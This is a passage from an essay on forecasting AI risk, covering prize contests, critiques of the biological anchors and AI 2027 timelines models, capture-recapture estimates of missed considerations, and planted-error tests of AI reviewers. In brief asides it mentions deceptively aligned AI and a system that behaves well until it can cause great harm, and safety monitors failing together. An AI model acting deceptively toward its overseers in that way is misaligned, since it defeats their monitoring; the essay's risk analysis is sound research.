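Smaller prizes of $15,000 to $200,000 would go to useful work that didn't reach these thresholds. Beckstead wrote that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but wouldn't have won a large prize.

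People who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety might not admit that it was a mistake, so the fund arranged for a separate jury of superforecasters to look for deserving entries that the fund had passed over. It promised at least $200,000 if the jury found one in a major category. This protected entrants against stubborn judges, but the large prizes still rewarded a change in the fund's opinion, so a persuasive mistake would have earned as much as a real discovery.

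The experiment ended before it produced any results. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, seven weeks after the announcement, as FTX collapsed. Beckstead then told entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that loss of control would lead to an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) based two thirds of the grade on how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges' estimates already ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first question and from about 5% to 50% for the second.

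Of the 135 entries, these six won, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Winning essay, shortened title | Prize |
|---|---|
| AGI and the EMH | $50,000 |
| Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn | $50,000 |
| Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default | $37,500 |
| AGI Catastrophe and Takeover | $37,500 |
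| Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe | $25,000 |
| 'Dissolving' AI Risk | $25,000 |

In an essay on the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), three authors used economics to argue that people who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save, which should push up interest rates. They concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Bond prices are a useful outside source of information because most AI researchers don't study them. But they show only what investors believed, and investors may have overlooked AI themselves.

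Most of the winners argued for less concern. Some readers took this to mean that the foundation now worried less, but Schukraft replied that the essays together hadn't changed the judges' views very much. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. Schukraft also wrote that the judges disagreed with some of the conclusions and that another panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. The foundation didn't publish the judges' estimates from before and after they read the essays, though this would have been an easy way to measure what the contest achieved.

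Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament's main challenge was its much lower estimates, which are a good reason to look for an error but don't show where it is.

### Biological anchors

The foundation's own forecast of AI timelines shows how critics can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that she first used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computing the training would need with 2020 methods. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to find when developers could afford that much. Her central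 estimate was around the 2050s, which now looks decades too late.

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the date was too late. In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander picks out two of Yudkowsky's objections as the most persuasive: that biology is a poor guide to how much computing AI needs, and that AI advances through unpredictable new approaches rather than gradual gains in efficiency.

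In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that the main fault in Cotra's model was its low estimate of the annual growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A 2025 review by John Crox had found this underestimate by comparing the model's inputs with later data. The figure for algorithms was especially low. Cotra had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress that existed at the time, so anyone else who built a similar model would probably have made the same error.

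A mistake in one growth rate has a large effect. Suppose AI needs a million times more effective compute than it has, and spending and hardware together double the amount of computing every year. If algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 and the wait is

ln(1,000,000) / ln(2.6) ≈ 14.5 years

If they become three times as efficient each year, the growth factor is 6 and the wait is only 7.7 years. These figures are invented, but they show that a model can include every important factor and still be wrong by years.

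The original model omitted the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this effect, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. But Alexander notes that the omission can't explain why progress has beaten the forecast, because this kind of acceleration had barely begun as of early 2026.

Earlier reviewers had focused on other problems. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises a review of the draft from April 2020, which mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach to its rival anchors. The XPT's superforecasters estimated several of the inputs in 2022, and their estimates would have made the forecast worse. With their figures, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

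In 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations. She listed several reasons, but none was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Discussion had moved her estimate in the right direction without revealing the largest error.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside its *AI 2027* scenario. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's equations and code, and argued that they didn't justify its early dates.

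One of the main targets was an assumption about time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. If AI had started out a thousand times less capable, it would need ten more doublings, all within the same 50 months. The model's dates therefore depended surprisingly little on how capable AI already was. Titotal also found that the curve fitted the past data poorly.

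An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI system that could match people on tasks of any length would have one. But little evidence supported the figure of 10%, which largely determined the date. The model's published description included the figure, so any reviewer could have worked out the consequence with a line of algebra. A critic only needed to check the model more carefully than the modellers and their reviewers had, and didn't need to know more about AI than the modellers did.

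The project accepted some of the corrections, and in December 2025 it replaced the model with a new one that put the full automation of coding years later. Its forecasters have since moved their own dates earlier again. titotal was right about faults in the model, but the early dates may still prove closer to the truth than the later ones.

### The critics nobody remembers

Yudkowsky's critique is famous partly because AI arrived faster than Cotra's model predicted. Most other critics of the model have been forgotten. In his retrospective, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander says that people who challenged the model's assumptions at the time mostly turned out to be wrong. Listening to all the critics would have made several good assumptions worse, but someone who knew only the successful critique would conclude that the foundation should have listened to its critics.

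Some critics would be right by chance alone. Suppose ten critics say a forecast date is too early and ten say it is too late. Unless the forecast is correct, ten of them will be right about the direction. If each gives a different reason and only one reason is correct, nine of those ten will be right by luck. Readers who remember the direction of a criticism but not the argument will give all ten the same credit.

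The bias can also work against critics. If a critic gets a panel to correct an error before publishing, nobody sees the mistaken forecast, and the critic gets no credit. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may even look like a false alarm.

To find out how often outside critics are right, one would have to collect their criticisms before knowing the outcome, then score all of them, with separate scores for the conclusion and the reason behind it. The 135 entries to Open Philanthropy's contest would be a good place to start. Entrants finished them by the end of May 2023, the foundation encouraged them to publish, and several years of AI progress have since tested many of the claims. Scoring the 129 losing entries as well as the six winners would also show whether the judges could tell which considerations mattered.

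## Estimating what is still missing and allowing for it

Critics and prizes can bring in considerations from outside, but a panel still has to decide when to stop looking and how far to trust its answer. The overlap between its members' lists gives some idea of how many considerations are missing. The panel can also adjust its forecast for the missing considerations, though it has to guess how much difference they would make.

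### Counting from the overlap between lists

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and then catching a second sample. If half of the second sample carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for two reviewers who separately list the considerations that bear on a forecast.

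Suppose there are N considerations, and the reviewers notice any one of them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their lists should then contain about n₁ = Np₁ and n₂ = Np₂ considerations, with m = Np₁p₂ in common, so

n₁n₂ / m = N

If two reviewers list 20 and 15 considerations, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they name 25 different considerations, which leaves an estimated 5 unlisted.

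For larger panels, the statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that uses three counts: the number of different considerations that anyone named (S), the number that exactly one member named (f₁) and the number that exactly two members named (f₂). The estimated total is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

We can estimate how many considerations a panel missed from how many it mentioned exactly once and exactly twice. If the members of a large panel together mention each consideration λ times on average, and all considerations are equally easy to notice, the expected shares mentioned zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives e^(−λ), the share that nobody mentioned. If a panel names 40 considerations, 16 of them once and 8 of them twice, about 16²/(2 × 8) = 16 are missing. When some considerations are harder to notice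 than others, the true number missing tends to be higher, so the formula gives a lower limit.

The estimate can depend on very few items. If only one of the 40 considerations had come up exactly twice, the formula would give an estimate of 128 missing considerations. If none had, it would involve dividing by zero.

Software developers have used these methods since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested them on eight specifications that professionals at NASA had inspected. They formed every possible team from the people who had read each specification, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists and compared it with the known number. The median estimates were consistently too low.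 No estimator was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, but with four or five, the best ones had a median error of 5% to 16%.

Chao's estimator was usually among the closest but occasionally gave absurd results. A follow-up, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998), found that with two inspectors the estimator could give four times the true number, and that it gave no estimate for 29% of pairs. With four inspectors, the worst overestimate was 2.2 times the true number, and the estimator gave no estimate for 9% of teams.

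The known defects in the NASA documents were those found during later development. Any defect that nobody ever found is missing from the "true" number too, so the estimates may have been even further below the real total.

### Considerations that leave no trace

Capture-recapture assumes that reviewers notice things independently. The table shows what happens to the two-reviewer estimate when they don't.

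| Situation | Length of lists | In common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 20 and 15 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, plus ten considerations that neither could notice | 20 and 15 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Two AI models that tend to overlook the same things | 70 and 70 | 57 | 86 | 100 |
| Two specialists in different subjects | 25 and 25 | 8 | 78 | 50 |

In the second row, the ten extra considerations don't change either list, so no formula based on the lists can detect them. If none of the five judges in the earlier example could have noticed the test results, their lists would look just as complete even though they omitted those results.

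The third row assumes that omissions have the same correlation, 0.39, that Kohli found between AI judges' wrong answers. The two models together name 83 dangers, so the estimate is that about three are missing, when the true number is 17. An organiser who relied on this estimate would probably stop looking far too early.

Specialists from different fields cause the opposite error. In the fourth row, an engineer notices 80% of the 25 technical considerations and 20% of the 25 institutional ones, while an economist does the reverse. Their lists overlap so little that the estimate is much too high. Mixed panels are a good way to find considerations, but they make it harder to estimate how many are still missing.

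A panel on AI risk cannot correct its estimates with a standard factor, because it has no completed inspections from which to calculate one. In software inspections, where such data exist, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved their estimates with a factor based on experience (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to correct estimates using errors from earlier inspections, and identified theoretical limits to this approach and confirmed them in the data.

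Considerations are also harder to count than software defects. If an organiser decides that only 8 of the 10 items matched across the original lists are really the same, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5. A count also gives every consideration the same weight. Five missing considerations might be trivial, or one of them might triple the odds of a catastrophe, so the estimate can help a panel decide whether to keep looking but not how to change its forecast.

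### Planting omissions to test reviewers

An organiser can directly measure how often reviewers notice omissions by making some deliberately. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting false defects in software before testing it. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted omissions and 24 real ones, the real total should be about 24/0.8 = 30. This assumes that planted and real omissions are equally easy to find. Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find, in which case the estimate is again too low.

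Researchers have recently used this method to test AI systems that review scientific papers.

| Study | Planted errors | Best single system | Several systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in 10 psychology papers | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in papers from eight subject areas | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| *ProReviewer* | One in each of 115 papers | 27% | – |

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) is the most relevant of these because some of the planted errors were deletions. The first set of errors proved too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by removing information. In one paper he deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. He then tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial reviewing tools. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. One was a missing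 statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader might ask whether they had left out unfavourable results.

All eleven systems in Litvak's results missed the same seven planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would have been 0.015. Running the same model three times found nothing new. But Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand, so a few of the seven may not have been fair tests.

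Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, altered equations, claims, reasoning and experimental methods instead. Six models together found 11.7 percentage points more of the errors than the best one alone. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a much lower detection rate, partly because it used smaller models and counted an error as found only if the final review mentioned it as a weakness. In some cases the system identified the error in its notes but left it out of the review, so an organiser who reads only the final review would miss it.

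None of these rates measures false alarms. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and he didn't check whether the other comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues deployed their system, users complained mostly about false positives and minor points.

A planted omission can also show how much reassurance a clean review should give. Suppose an analysis has a 50% chance of omitting something important, and a reviewer would notice such an omission with probability d. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that something is missing becomes

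0.5(1 − d) / (0.5(1 − d) + 0.5) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Chance of noticing the omission | Chance that it exists after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 71% | 22% |
| 27% | 42% |
| 0% | 50% |

For AI risk, an organiser could remove an important premise from a finished analysis, such as the possibility that safety monitors all fail together, and count how many reviewers ask about it. The organiser should plant several kinds of omission and report a separate rate for each, since a reviewer might notice missing technical evidence but not missing economics. Litvak suggests using such rates to estimate how common each kind of error is. If reviewers catch only 10% of one kind, the true number is about ten times the number they find. But he notes that this fails when no system can catch a kind of error, because the number found is then zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

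The organiser can also remove only considerations they already know. Considerations that an earlier panel actually overlooked might make a harder test. An old forecast of AI timelines that left out AI's effect on AI research would be suitable, though reviewers who know the later debate would find the gap too easily.

### If the argument is unsound

Once the search has ended, the panel has to decide what to do about anything it has failed to find. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk analysis gives only the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

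P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone adds one in a million to the probability. The corrected estimate is then about a thousand times the report's figure and hardly depends on that figure.

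Estimates of AI risk are much higher, so the effect is usually smaller. At the end of the eight-week debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. In the table, each side's argument is assumed to have a 10% chance of being unsound.

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Sceptics' 0.12% becomes | Concerned group's 20% becomes |
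|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 0.61% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 20.0% |

The allowance raises the sceptics' low estimate and usually lowers the concerned group's high one, but the sceptics' estimate changes far more in relative terms. If the sceptics think that being wrong would put them in roughly the concerned group's position, their estimate should rise to 2.1%, 17 times their original figure.

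The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a single premise, but now the panel doesn't know which premise might be false. P(X | not A) therefore has to cover every way of being wrong, including those in which the danger is smaller than the panel thought. It also covers flawed arguments that reach a correct conclusion. Ord and colleagues give an example from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, whose safety case relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the limit of two in a billion in an influential earlier analysis.

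A panel could use error rates in published research to estimate P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. They also cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and transcription errors. Arguments about AI risk depend more on judgment than most biomedical papers do, and later events have tested few of them, so 10% seems low as an estimate of P(not A).

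A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of being unsound, both fail 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.39, both fail 4.5% of the time. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments, each of which still offers some protection if the previous one fails. Any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should lose their electric charge only under physically unlikely conditions. If they lost it anyway, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter.

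The formula can also count the allowance for error twice. It applies to the result of an explicit calculation, such as Carlsmith's six steps, but a forecaster who simply answers 0.12% may already have allowed for being wrong. The organiser should ask each forecaster for an estimate before and after any such allowance. Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the panel members may all have made the same allowance or all have made none.

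### Incomplete lists of accidents

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same problem, because they calculate the risk of an accident by adding up the sequences of failures they have identified. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as a pump's failure rate, model uncertainty concerns how to represent a process, and completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. The last kind includes phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to calculate.

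Distinguishing known omissions from unrecognised ones is useful for AI risk, since a panel can at least list the factors it knows about but can't calculate. For example, a model might leave out public reaction to a smaller disaster because nobody agrees on its probability. The panel can disclose that omission and give a rough range, and then needs a general allowance only for what it hasn't recognised.

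In its guidance on completeness, the NRC supplements better risk estimates with a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that plant operators can find and fix problems the analysts missed. The fire at Browns Ferry revealed a shared weakness in the plant's cooling systems without causing a meltdown, and engineers could then look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Monitoring works well when an unknown problem causes minor failures before a major one. Some dangers from AI would probably follow this pattern, but a system that behaved well until it could cause great harm would give little warning. Researchers also still have only imperfect ways to see why a model behaves as it does, whereas operators can inspect a reactor's cables. So for AI, monitoring can replace only part of the allowance.

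The generous aircraft distances at Castle Bravo were a simpler safeguard, because they worked without anyone knowing what the yield estimate had missed.

### How often physicists' error bars were too short

Physics has a long record of how much careful people leave out. When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light, they report a margin of error that should cover every source of error they know. Later, more precise measurements show whether that margin was wide enough.

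*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examined this record. If the margins are right, about 2% of true values should fall outside a 98% range. According to Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside. In seven other sets of measurements, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

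Some of the errors were shared. Six measurements before 1973 of a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry in the laws of physics agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had explained why when Henrion and Fischhoff wrote. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. He had considered viscosity, so his error was not an omission.

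*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes a clear omission. During the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron Collider near Geneva, nobody thought that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Then better monitoring revealed odd changes in the collider's magnetic field. After a long investigation, physicists found that current was leaking from the railway lines and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

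Bailey compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The table gives some of his results for how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than two or five times their combined margin of error, where each margin is one standard deviation.

| Field | Differ by more than 2 margins | Differ by more than 5 margins | Margins needed to cover 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
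| If errors followed a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Forecasts of society seem to understate uncertainty more than physical measurements do. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe a correction that treats the real standard deviation as an uncertain multiple of the stated one, with the multiple fitted to past errors. A bell curve gives a 5% chance that the truth lies more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate. The chance is about 25% with the correction that fits physical measurements, and almost 50% with the one that fits population and energy projections. The energy forecasters hadn't said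 how likely their ranges were to contain the truth, so the researchers had to assume 68%. If the forecasters had meant a lower probability, their record would look better.

People who get rapid feedback can do much better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that weather forecasters usually give reliable probabilities because they make many similar forecasts and soon see the results. People forecasting an AI catastrophe don't get this feedback.

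A panel could use this record to choose P(not A). In Henrion and Fischhoff's seven smaller sets, the median rate of surprises was 14%, which is 12 percentage points above the expected 2%. If the panel treats 12% as the chance of a serious unnoticed error, LEAP's 2% estimate for 2050 changes as follows.

| Risk if there is a serious error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 5.8% (odds tripled) | 2.5% |
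| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 7.8% |

Past measurements of physical constants help narrow down how often serious errors occur, but the result still depends mostly on how high the risk is if there is a serious error. That number can't come from physics, and past errors about AI are a better guide to it. Those errors mostly led forecasters to expect too little progress, which is a reason to put this risk above 2%, though not to set it at 50%.

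Even errors that are equally likely in either direction can justify raising a small estimate. Suppose the panel's 2% has a 50% chance of being right, a 25% chance of putting the odds ten times too low and a 25% chance of putting them ten times too high. The corresponding risks are 2%, 16.9% and 0.2%, and their weighted average is 5.3%. But this adjustment is correct only if 2% is the panel's middle value. Hammitt and Shlyakhter stress that a probability should equal the average of what one expects to believe after learning more. If the panel has already averaged over the ways it might be wrong, it shouldn't adjust again.

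### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence, assumes that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration. Statisticians who try to give a probability to a hypothesis that nobody has stated usually add a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) includes a catch-all in its version of Bayesian reasoning. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can give a sensible probability to an unstated hypothesis.

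Updating requires knowing how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. When an AI model passes a safety test, the result is evidence that such models are safe, because safe models usually pass. But nobody can say how likely a pass would be if "something else" were true.

Kyle Stanford argues that science gives strong reasons to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, and Stanford asks when this eliminative reasoning is reliable (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). It can fail if scientists never considered the true theory. Darwin, for instance, thought that parents' features directly caused similar features in their offspring. He didn't consider that the genetic material might be a common cause of both.

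If scientists have repeatedly missed theories as good as their best one, the catch-all should perhaps get at least as much probability as the best theory. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* works out the consequence. Suppose the best theory and the catch-all each start at 30%, and evidence then rules out all the other known theories. The best theory rises only to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 50%

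Evidence against known rivals can never take it any higher.

Applying this directly to AI risk would make a panel's estimate nearly useless. If the argument behind LEAP's 2% estimate had a 50% chance of being unsound, the estimate would become 1% plus half of the risk the panel assigned to that case. If that risk were 20%, the total would be 11%.

But a false theory can still produce an accurate forecast. Newton's mechanics is false in general but predicts most asteroid paths well enough, which is why Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory is adequate for its purpose rather than true. Darwin correctly expected offspring to resemble their parents despite his mistaken theory of heredity. So a forecaster can be almost certain that current theories of AI are incomplete and still put the chance that this seriously distorts a particular risk estimate at 10% or 20%. Forecasters also don't need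 a complete list of theories, because they can divide the probability between two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, without one.

Thinking of the missing hypothesis, which philosophers call awareness growth, creates a different difficulty. Aronowitz explains in *The Problem of New Theories* that Bayesian learning normally removes possibilities and keeps the relationships between the rest, but awareness growth requires adding a possibility.

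One proposal is to make room for a new hypothesis by reducing the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Suppose a panel gives 90% to no catastrophe, 6% to catastrophe through misuse and 4% to catastrophe through loss of control. It then discovers a third route to catastrophe and gives it 5%. The original probabilities become 85.5%, 5.7% and 3.8%. This is reasonable if the new route is unrelated to the others. But if the panel discovers that safety monitors fail together, catastrophe through misuse or loss of control also becomes more likely, and the panel has to re-estimate all its probabilities.

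### Whether an allowance can justify any number

A critic could fairly object that allowing for unknowns lets people justify any estimate they want. They can invoke hidden dangers to raise it or hidden safeguards to lower it, without having to name any.

The formula still limits how far an allowance can move the estimate. If a panel's argument gives a risk r and has a probability u of being unsound, the adjusted estimate must lie between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u. With r at 2% and u at 20%, that is between 1.6% and 21.6%. Even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument is unsound, anyone who uses an allowance to raise 2% to 30% must claim at least a 29% chance that it is unsound, and critics can ask for evidence for that claim.

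Ord and colleagues consider a more extreme version of the objection. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so their argument might seem to rule out every action. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough imagined harm could outweigh everything else however improbable it is. It replies that people who warn about AI disaster claim its probability is far from tiny. That is a good reply for estimates based on stated arguments, but it is weaker when most of the estimate comes from the allowance for what is missing.

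Hanson's readers raised the objection about physics too. Perry Metzger argued that widening error bars on a gut feeling is no more scientific than making them too short, and that wide bars hide useful information. Hanson replied that systematic error may be hard to estimate, but physicists can see their record of overconfidence and correct for it, so if they remain overconfident, they have chosen not to correct enough.

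Forecasters can follow Hanson's advice by testing an allowance on old forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of only 2.3% to 20.1%. The organisers could have moved every forecast part of the way towards 50%, on the assumption that an outcome is as likely as not if the argument behind its forecast is unsound. This would have improved these four forecasts but made correct forecasts of 98% for other outcomes less accurate. The table shows how many such correct forecasts would cancel the gain under a logarithmic score.

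| Chance that an argument is unsound | The 2.3% forecast becomes | A correct 98% forecast becomes | Correct forecasts that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 95.6% | 50 |
| 20% | 11.8% | 88.4% | 32 |
| 40% | 21.4% | 78.8% | 23 |

If the superforecasters had made 40 correct forecasts at 98% for every four misses like these, a 5% allowance would have helped them and a 20% allowance would have hurt them. But the four AI outcomes may amount to little more than one surprise, so choosing confidently between the rows would require many unrelated forecasts.

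A record of missing considerations would be even more useful than a record of missed outcomes. Suppose reviewers of 20 old analyses find that 5 left out something important. If the analyses were independent, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 47%. If errors on different analyses had a correlation of 0.3, the 20 would provide only about as much information as three independent ones, and the range would be far wider. The reviewers could still record the direction and size of each omission's effect on the estimate, which would give the next panel some basis for estimating P(X | not A).

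One of Hanson's readers suggested publishing the original range together with the field's record of surprises. A panel on AI risk could do the same by reporting, for example, a risk of 2% if its reasoning is sound and 3.6% after allowing for a 20% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the risk is 10%. Readers who disagree could then substitute their own figures. When someone finds a missing consideration, the panel should include it in the first number and reconsider the allowance, so that it doesn't count the same omission twice.
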